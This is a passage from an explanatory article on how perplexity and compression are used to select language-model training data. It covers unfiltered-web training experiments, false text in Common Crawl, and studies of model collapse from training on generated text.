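| Random | 6.85 | 7.16 |
| Highest perplexity | 6.89 | 7.09 |
| ZIP | 7.08 | 7.28 |

ZIP scored highest for both models, but only 0.23 and 0.12 points above random selection. Choosing the examples with the highest perplexity made little difference, which suggests that variety across the collection matters more than how surprising each example is.

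Length could also explain ZIP's lead. Short texts compress less well, and ZIP's examples for Mistral averaged 543 tokens, while randomly selected ones averaged 976. For the same number of tokens, ZIP therefore provided 10,000 examples and random selection about 5,600. A comparison with randomly selected examples of the same length as ZIP's would have been useful.

The assumption of constant quality is essential because random strings of words are harder to compress than any real text, as Hadad and colleagues found. A program that selected only for a low compression ratio would choose nonsense if the pool contained any. Yin and colleagues started with a pool that others had already selected for quality, and ChatGPT rated the examples chosen by each method about equally, with averages between 3.95 and 4.10 out of 5. The "law" therefore applies to choosing among good examples and doesn't justify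 preferring web pages that compress poorly.

### Training without a filter

Filters leave less text to train on, which is a bigger problem for larger training runs. The strictest ones keep only 1% to 2% of Common Crawl, so developers of the largest models may run short. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested whether filters still help when a developer has plenty of computing power but limited text.

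They drew 670 million tokens at random from a version of Common Crawl from before 2023, and applied five filters to them.

| Filter | Share of text kept |
|---|---|
| At least two occurrences of common English words | 50.4% |
| Limits on repeated lines, paragraphs and phrases | 45.3% |
| English pages only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds removal of duplicates and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

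They then trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version and on the unfiltered text, repeating the text many times if that helped. The main measure was a model's average surprisal on three collections of cleaner text, including educational web pages.

With little computing power, unfiltered text was the worst choice. The smallest model never did better on it than on text from the four looser filters, and the trend suggested that more training would not change this. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on unfiltered text than on text from any of the five filters, given enough training. The largest of these models gave the best result overall when trained on unfiltered text, with an average surprisal of 3.37 nats, or a perplexity of about 29.

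The strictest filter was at a disadvantage because it kept only 2.1% of the 670 million tokens, or 14 million. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of text filtered just as strictly. The unfiltered text still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

None of the five filters uses perplexity, so the experiment doesn't directly test the methods described above. But Mohri and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that looser perplexity filters help when text is scarce. This fits the same pattern, in which the best filter becomes less strict as computing power grows relative to the supply of text.

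Much of the discarded text was also not junk, since the English filter removed 72% of the tokens and many of those pages must have been ordinary writing in other languages. A large model may learn things from such pages that carry over to English. The main measure may also favour the unfiltered text. The paper cites a study in which a quality classifier improved benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text. But on three benchmarks of simple questions, Mohri and colleagues found roughly the same trends as with surprisal, though the results were much noisier.

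### Shuffled pages and random strings

To find out how much bad text a model could tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the unfiltered text. One was random strings from a vocabulary of 10,000 made-up words, and the other was additional web pages with their words in random order.

Random strings and shuffled pages both hurt the smallest model. As models grew, the harm from random strings nearly disappeared, and shuffled pages began to help. Models with 330 million parameters, trained on about 11 billion tokens, did better with shuffled pages than without them, even when there was several times as much shuffled text as normal text. The exception was the model with eight times as much, which was still catching up when the experiment ended.

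The shuffled pages probably helped because they still showed which words occur together. For example, "France" and "Paris" stay close together when "The capital of France is Paris" is shuffled. The added pages also covered subjects that the original text didn't. A large model can apparently learn from them without learning to write in random order, because it can distinguish shuffled from ordinary text after a few words. It can't do this at the first word, where the advantage disappeared.

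Shuffled pages would have very high perplexity under any model that has learned grammar, so a filter that removes high-perplexity pages would discard them even though they can help training. Mohri and colleagues got the gain by adding shuffled pages to a small fixed supply of text, but a developer who had the original pages would do better to use them unshuffled.

### Extrapolating to the whole archive

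The experiments used a tiny part of the web. To estimate what would happen with all of it, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison on up to 10 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. With larger collections, models needed disproportionately more training on the unfiltered text to match those trained on the filtered text. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes.

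They extended this trend to the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the text. Under both assumptions, they predicted that the unfiltered archive would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ operations. That is 2,000 times the paper's estimate for the largest training runs, 5 × 10²⁶, and ten times a forecast it cites for 2030.

The full archive is 24,000 times as large as the biggest collection tested, so a small change in the trend could move the crossing point a long way. The implied models are also very large. The paper approximates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. At 10³⁰ operations, four passes through the archive would therefore imply a model with about 170 trillion parameters. At 600 tokens per parameter, the same compute would imply about 17 trillion parameters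 and 40 passes. In the experiments, results sometimes got worse again after very many passes.

Mohri and colleagues list further limits. They tested only one standard network design, without later training stages or changes to the data mix during training. Designs that use only part of the network for each token might be less stable on noisy text. The full archive has more duplicates than a small sample, and newer snapshots contain more machine-written pages. They still expect filtering to matter when computing power is the limiting factor, as it currently is for any attempt to train on the whole web.

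### False text that looks like good text

A model can disregard random strings because they look different from normal text, but it can't use form to detect a false statement that looks like a true one. Mohri and colleagues say such statements could do real harm. They expect that a model would learn the wrong capital of France if it read "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough. Krestnikov's experiments with one consistent false rule also suggest that models can learn falsehoods this way.

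They argue that such text is rare in Common Crawl. They searched for pages with keywords matching questions from four subjects in the exam benchmark MMLU, then had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer.

| Subject | Supporting pages per question | Contradicting pages per question |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
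| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Supporting pages were at least 12 times as common as contradicting ones. But the study used exam questions in specialised subjects, which favours a high ratio because few people hold or spread false beliefs about those subjects. The ratio could be very different for a folk remedy or a political rumour. The paper also describes the study as very brief.

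A formula in the paper's appendix gives the condition under which a filter would help. It assumes that a model gives an answer a probability equal to that answer's share of the relevant training text. Let *P* be the share of this text that supports the right answer, and let *r* be the rate at which the filter keeps wrong text divided by the rate at which it keeps right text. After filtering, the right answer's share is

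$$P' = \frac{P}{P + (1 - P)\,r}$$

Suppose 90% of the relevant pages are right. A filter that keeps half of the right pages and a quarter of the wrong ones has an *r* of 0.5 and raises the share of right pages to 94.7%. If it keeps right and wrong pages equally often, *r* is 1 and the share doesn't change. If it keeps half of the right pages and 80% of the wrong ones, *r* is 1.6 and the share falls to 84.9%.

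For a perplexity filter, *r* depends on the subject. It is probably below 1 where false pages are also garbled or full of keywords. It can rise above 1 where people repeat a misconception in familiar phrases and the correction appears mainly in technical papers, because the misconception would then have lower perplexity than the correction.

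## Training models on generated text

Developers who train models on web pages increasingly use text generated by earlier models. If every new model is trained on the output of the last one, rare words and facts can disappear, and the writing becomes narrower and less accurate. Researchers call this model collapse. They measure it with perplexity, and some also use perplexity to choose training documents that might prevent it.

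### How a rare fact disappears

Suppose that a fact appears in 1% of the statements about some subject, and that a model has learned this frequency exactly. The model writes 100 statements, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of them contains the fact is

$$(1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If the fact is missing from the sample, the second model can't learn it, and neither can any later model. Otherwise the fact appears once (a chance of 37%), twice (18%) or more often (8%), and the second model learns that frequency. The third model learns from a random sample of the second model's output, so the fact can be lost at this step too. The chance that it has disappeared is 53% after two rounds and 62% after three.

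A larger sample makes a fact less likely to disappear, but rare facts can still be lost. In a sample of 1,000 statements, a fact that appears in 1% of statements has only a 0.004% chance of disappearing in one round, but a fact that appears in 0.1% has a 37% chance.

Suppose half of a model's statements repeat one common fact and the other half are divided equally among 50 rare ones. If a second model is trained on 100 of these statements, about 18 of the rare facts will be missing from its training data, while the common one will almost certainly be included. The second model's output is easier to predict because it contains fewer different statements, but human text that mentions a missing fact is harder for that model to predict. If it gives the fact a probability of 0.01% instead of 1%, the fact's surprisal rises from 6.6 to 13.3 bits.

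*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that under these idealised conditions, the process ends with a single statement repeated forever. A fact that makes up 1% of the statements at the start has a 1% chance of being the one repeated, and otherwise disappears. The paper calls the loss of rare events "early" collapse, and uses "late" collapse for when the output hardly resembles the original text. Real models also introduce errors, which the next model then learns.

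### Perplexity of real text and of generated text

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on unseen articles from 115 to 34. They then used the model to generate the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block in the training articles, producing an artificial collection of the same size. They trained the next model on that collection and repeated the process for nine generations.

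When the training data kept none of the original text, perplexity on the real test articles rose by 20 to 28 points. (The paper's wording is "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", but its chart, which runs from 35 to 60, fits only an increase of that size.) When the training data included a random 10% of the original text at every generation, and training ran for twice as many passes, perplexity rose only slightly.

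They also used the first model, which was trained on real articles, to score the text that later models generated. With each generation, more of this text had low perplexity, meaning that the first model assigned it high probability. But a small share had very high perplexity, and the first model would rarely have generated it. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

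The first perplexity measures how well a new model predicts human writing, and the second measures how well a model trained on real text predicts the new model's writing. A third version measures how well each model predicts its own output. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, tracked this third version while repeatedly training Google's Gemma 3 1B on generated text.

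| Text | Scoring model | Change over the generations |
|---|---|---|
| Real articles | Each new model | Perplexity rises |
| Generated text | The first model, trained on real text | More text with low perplexity, and a longer tail of very high perplexity |
| Generated text | The model that wrote it | Perplexity stays stable between generations 5 and 10, while the text gets worse |

By the eighth generation, Gemma kept repeating "the neighboring kingdoms of the neighboring kingdoms." The last row alone does not show the decline.

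Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and therefore removes unusual text more quickly than the random sampling in the rare-fact example. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, repeated the experiment with ordinary random sampling and no human-written prompts. Perplexity on real text still rose, from 47 to 102 over ten generations, so beam search can't be the only cause. Repetition alone doesn't explain the result either, because the later models did even worse when Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases.

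### Training on predictable documents

Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues wanted to know which documents cause the most damage. In *Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2024), they measure collapse mainly by how concentrated a model's predictions are. For each of 1,000 prompts, they take the 100 most probable next tokens and compute the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

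$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{k} |q_i - q_k|}{2m\sum_i q_i}$$

Here the *q*s are the probabilities and *m* is the number of tokens. With four tokens at 0.25 each, *G* is 0. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 0.25, and with one token at 0.97 and three at 0.01, it is 0.72. A second measure is the share of prompts for which one token has a probability above 0.99. The researchers also measured the variety of words in the generated text and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the sensible ending to a description.

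In the first experiment, Llama 2 7B trained for ten rounds on its own output, using prompts from Wikipedia, BBC news and scientific abstracts. Its predictions became more concentrated, its word variety fell by 7.5%, and its accuracy on HellaSwag fell by about 23% relative to its starting value.

Next, they took 10,000 human-written documents and 10,000 that Llama 2 had generated, sorted each set by perplexity under the original Llama 2, and divided it into ten groups of 1,000. They trained a separate copy of the original model on each group. Training on documents with lower perplexity led to more concentrated predictions, whether the documents were human-written or generated. At similar perplexities, generated documents harmed the models more than human-written ones did.

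Predictability therefore seems to matter in addition to authorship, but the groups also differed in subject. Wikipedia articles had much lower perplexity than the abstracts, so the most predictable human documents were probably mostly Wikipedia articles. One of the paper's examples, a passage on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, has a perplexity of only 1.6, probably because Llama 2 had seen its wording many times. Training on this passage again teaches the model little, even though nothing is wrong with it.

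Concentrated predictions aren't always a fault. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.995 after "The capital of France is" counts as collapsed on that prompt, although the prediction is right. A rise in the Gini coefficient is a bad sign only if the correct continuations are more varied than the model's predictions.

### Choosing surprising documents

Gambetta and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on the documents it predicts least well. They start with a pool of 15,000 human-written documents and add 1,000 generated ones at every step. The current model scores the whole pool, and the 1,000 documents with the highest perplexity become its next training set. The scores must be recomputed each time because they change as the model learns. After a round of training mostly on news articles, for example, the perplexity of news falls, and the next selection contains more scientific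 abstracts.

This kept predictions less concentrated than any alternative did, including training on a random sample of human documents. It also gave slightly higher accuracy on HellaSwag than the human sample did. The same pattern held for three other models.

Nearly all the selected documents were human-written, however, so much of the benefit may come from using perplexity to find human text. That worked because the pool always contained plenty of human text and no garbled pages. On the open web, the same rule would also select garbled pages. Gambetta and colleagues suggest an upper limit on perplexity but didn't test one.

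The researchers didn't test factual accuracy either. HellaSwag measures whether a model recognises a plausible sequence of events, and a model can do that well while getting names and dates wrong. The researchers also note that the method may not help on other tasks.

In Le's experiments, the pool contained only generated text, and selecting predictable text sped up the collapse. OPT-125m produced the training text for each generation, and a filter kept either the half to which the model assigned the highest probability or a random half. After ten generations, the training text still contained 57% of the original rare words when the filter kept a random half, but only 5% when it kept the most likely half.

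Le tested the opposite filter, which favoured rare words, on a much simpler model that was trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and predicts each word from the previous two. After 12 generations, 56% of the rare words survived with the filter, compared with 20% without it. But perplexity on real text rose to 12.3 times its starting value with the filter, compared with 7.7 times without it, because the sentences with rare words also contained more errors.

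*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, a theoretical paper from 2025, proves that, under certain conditions, a model can avoid collapse by filtering its output by its own confidence, even with no real data. The paper recommends this approach, which is nearly the opposite of choosing surprising documents. Such a filter could remove errors if the model is less confident when it is wrong, but it could also remove rare facts, because models tend to be less confident about those too.

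### The missing tail in generated text

Generated text can also harm a model that trains on it only once. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, compared human-written text from Dolma with Cosmopedia, a collection generated by the open model Mixtral 8x7B. Measured with Llama 3 8B, the human texts had perplexities from near 1 to over 100, with a long tail of high values. Nearly all the generated texts had perplexities below 14.

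Zhu and colleagues attribute the missing tail partly to top-k and nucleus sampling, which exclude improbable tokens. Comparing Dolma with Cosmopedia exaggerates the effect, though, because Dolma draws on many kinds of sources, while a single model wrote all of Cosmopedia. Some of Dolma's tail must also be noise.

They then trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on mixtures of the two collections. The table shows perplexity on real text, and its last two columns give accuracy in percent.

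| Share of generated text | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, European Parliament debates | Average of seven benchmarks | Easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.3 | 30.7 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| 25% | 25.9 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 43.9 |
| 50% | 27.6 | 42.0 | 41.6 | 44.0 |
| 75% | 30.7 | 56.3 | 41.2 | 44.5 |
| 100% | 46.1 | 129.8 | 40.3 | 46.3 |

Perplexity on real text rose with every increase in generated training text, and most steeply when no human text was left. Training loss fell because generated text is easier to predict, so choosing a model by training loss alone would have selected the worst predictor of real text.

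The benchmark scores hardly changed, although Zhu and colleagues describe a gradual decline. The model whose training data was half generated text scored almost the same as the one trained on none, and the model trained only on generated text did best on the science questions. GPT-2 is too small to do well on most of these tests, which may hide real differences. Still, perplexity on Wikipedia nearly doubled while average accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points, so perplexity on real text is a poor guide to how much ability a model has lost.

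Filtering the generated text by perplexity helped somewhat. For this test, Zhu and colleagues used an OLMo model with 237 million parameters.

| Training text | Tokens seen in training | Perplexity on real Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 8.4 billion | 187 |
| Half human, half generated | 8.4 billion | 260 |
| Generated only | 8.4 billion | 1,606 |
| Generated, large selection by perplexity | 9.0 billion | 1,193 |
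| Generated, small selection by perplexity, repeated 14 times | 13.7 billion | 738 |

The perplexity filter did better than three other ways of selecting generated text, but the result was still far worse than training on half human text. The last row also isn't a fair comparison, because that model was trained on over 60% more tokens. A filter can't add text that the generating model never produced. The paper doesn't specify whether the perplexity filter kept the more or the less surprising texts, so the experiment can't show which are more useful.

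### Editing only the predictable tokens

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to start with human text and change very little of it. Llama 3 8B computes the probability of every token in a document. The program replaces only tokens with a probability of 0.99 or higher, drawing each replacement from the model's eight most probable candidates. This preserves the surprising words that make up the tail.

Most of the selected tokens probably don't change either. If the program draws in proportion to the model's probabilities, it will pick the original token at least 99% of the time. In one dataset, 12.5% of tokens were above the threshold, so at most about one token in 800 would change.

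For a simple linear model, Zhu and colleagues prove that such editing limits the damage. With *T* examples, *d* input variables and noise of variance σ², the errors after *n* rounds of training are

$$E_{\text{generated}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T - d - 1} \times n, \qquad E_{\text{edited}} \leq \frac{2\sigma^2 d}{T - d - 1}$$

After ten rounds of training on purely generated data, the error is ten times as large as after one round. With editing, it is never more than twice as large. The proof is for a linear model, which is far simpler than a language model, and it assumes that no data point changes more than once.

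In practice, the gains from editing the training text were small. Zhu and colleagues continued training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on medical abstracts. Its average score on five medical benchmarks was 40.9 with edited abstracts and 38.8 with the originals. For Llama 3 8B, the scores were 56.5 and 56.0.

The method could also introduce factual errors. In "The capital of France is Paris", the last word may well pass the threshold for replacement, and almost any replacement would make the sentence false. In one of the paper's examples, an instruction to "count unique words" became "calculate unique words", which makes less sense. Zhu and colleagues measured benchmark scores but not how many edited sentences were still true.

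### Keeping the original text

Most experiments that show severe collapse discard the human text after the first generation, which developers don't have to do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the original data and adding generated data to it. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), they found this in experiments with language models and with diffusion models, which are often used to generate images. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes their theoretical result as a limit on how far the models can drift from the original data.

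Le's word-prediction model allows a direct comparison. These are the results after 12 generations on Darwin's book, where "fresh" means newly drawn human text.

| Training text in each generation | Rare words kept | Rare words in the fresh text alone | Perplexity on real text, as a multiple of the starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated only | 20% | – | 7.7 |
| 10% fresh | 49% | 15% | 2.8 |
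| 30% fresh | 75% | 40% | 1.6 |
| 50% fresh | 86% | 60% | 1.3 |
| All earlier text kept | 100% | – | 1.3 |

Adding any amount of fresh text eventually stopped the decline, at a level that depended on the amount. Generated text also preserved some knowledge. With 30% fresh text, the fresh part contained 40% of the rare words, and the generated part raised the total to 75%. Keeping all earlier text preserves every rare word by definition, because the measure counts words in the training text, which still includes the original text. Even so, perplexity on real text rose by 30%.

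Random sampling explains nearly all of this simple model's loss of rare words. Le simulated repeated draws from the word frequencies, without any language model, and the simulation predicted the share of rare words to within 3 percentage points. When OPT-125m trained only on generated text, it kept far more rare words than this simulation predicted. Le attributes this to restarting every generation from OPT's pretrained weights, which still contained words missing from the training text.

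Some theoretical results are more pessimistic. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable without outside intervention, and that mixing in a steadily smaller share of real data fails to prevent it in the long run. Accumulation also shrinks the share of real data. If each round adds as much generated text as there was original text, the original makes up an eleventh of the total after ten rounds. The results may still be compatible, because an accumulated collection also contains the output of the earliest models, which is closer to human writing.

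Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. *Context Collapse* reports an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that researchers have used the term for several different failures. In Le's experiment, 10% fresh text kept errors from growing without limit, but the model still lost half the rare words, so it collapsed only if the term includes losing rare knowledge. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues describe the evidence on the severity of collapse as fragmented. They are developing a standard set of tests called collapsebench.

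### Measuring the loss of facts

Most of these studies measure variety or perplexity, which can change without affecting whether the text is true. Le therefore also invented 2,000 people and assigned each to one of 50 cities. The training text mentioned the 200 best-known people hundreds of times each and the 1,000 least-known about once each. Le then checked whether OPT-125m gave the right city the highest probability. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over generations 6 to 10. Each generation started from OPT's original weights in half the experiments and from the previous generation's weights in the other half.

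| Fresh text | Original weights, fixed facts | Previous weights, fixed facts | Original weights, 40% of facts change each generation | Previous weights, 40% of facts change each generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 36% | 4% | 9% |
| 30% | 19% | 65% | 12% | 28% |
| 50% | 32% | 81% | 23% | 46% |

A model trained only on fresh text got about 55% right. With 30% fresh text and the original weights, accuracy was about a third of that. The same proportion of fresh text had seemed fairly harmless in the experiment on Wikipedia articles, where perplexity rose from 47 and levelled off at 56. The two experiments used different texts, but a model can lose many rare facts with little effect on average perplexity because those facts take up so few tokens.

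Some of this loss comes from having less human text rather than from the generated text. A model trained on 30% fresh text is given far fewer correct statements about each person than one trained on 100%. Comparing it with a model trained on the fresh part alone would show how much the generated part helped or hurt.

Models that kept their previous weights retained far more facts, since they could add new facts to old ones. But they also retained people's old cities after those people had moved. With 30% fresh text and 40% of the facts changing each generation, they gave an outdated city for 21% of people, compared with 8% for models that started from the original weights. The training text may still repeat an outdated answer often, so the answer needn't have high surprisal.

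Keisha and colleagues tested knowledge of real subjects, using 100 exam questions in each of five areas such as geography and US history. They trained Gemma for up to about 15 generations on text that was 25%, 50% or 100% generated. Accuracy fell in all three cases, though the answers stayed well formed at first. On a question about why the Spanish came to the Americas, the model trained with 25% generated text initially gave the correct answer, "expanding territories under Spanish control", a probability of 0.999. By the tenth generation, it gave a wrong answer, "escaping oppression at home", a probability of 0.982. A detector based on surprisal would not have flagged either answer.

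The study's numbers should be read with some caution. All three conditions start from the same untrained model, generation 0, but in the example above that model answers correctly in two conditions and incorrectly in the third. The paper also reports an average accuracy of 72% for one style of question, but the corresponding chart only goes up to about 35%. The study provides better evidence that a model can become confidently wrong than it does about how quickly this happens.

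Keisha and colleagues also found that accuracy on questions about world religions fell 15 times more slowly when the training text was about religion. Over 14 generations, the reported rates amount to a loss of about 1 percentage point instead of about 12. Perplexity on real text also rose less, to 35 instead of 170. The comparison covers only 100 questions on one subject, and the paper doesn't show how the religious text affected the model's knowledge of other subjects.
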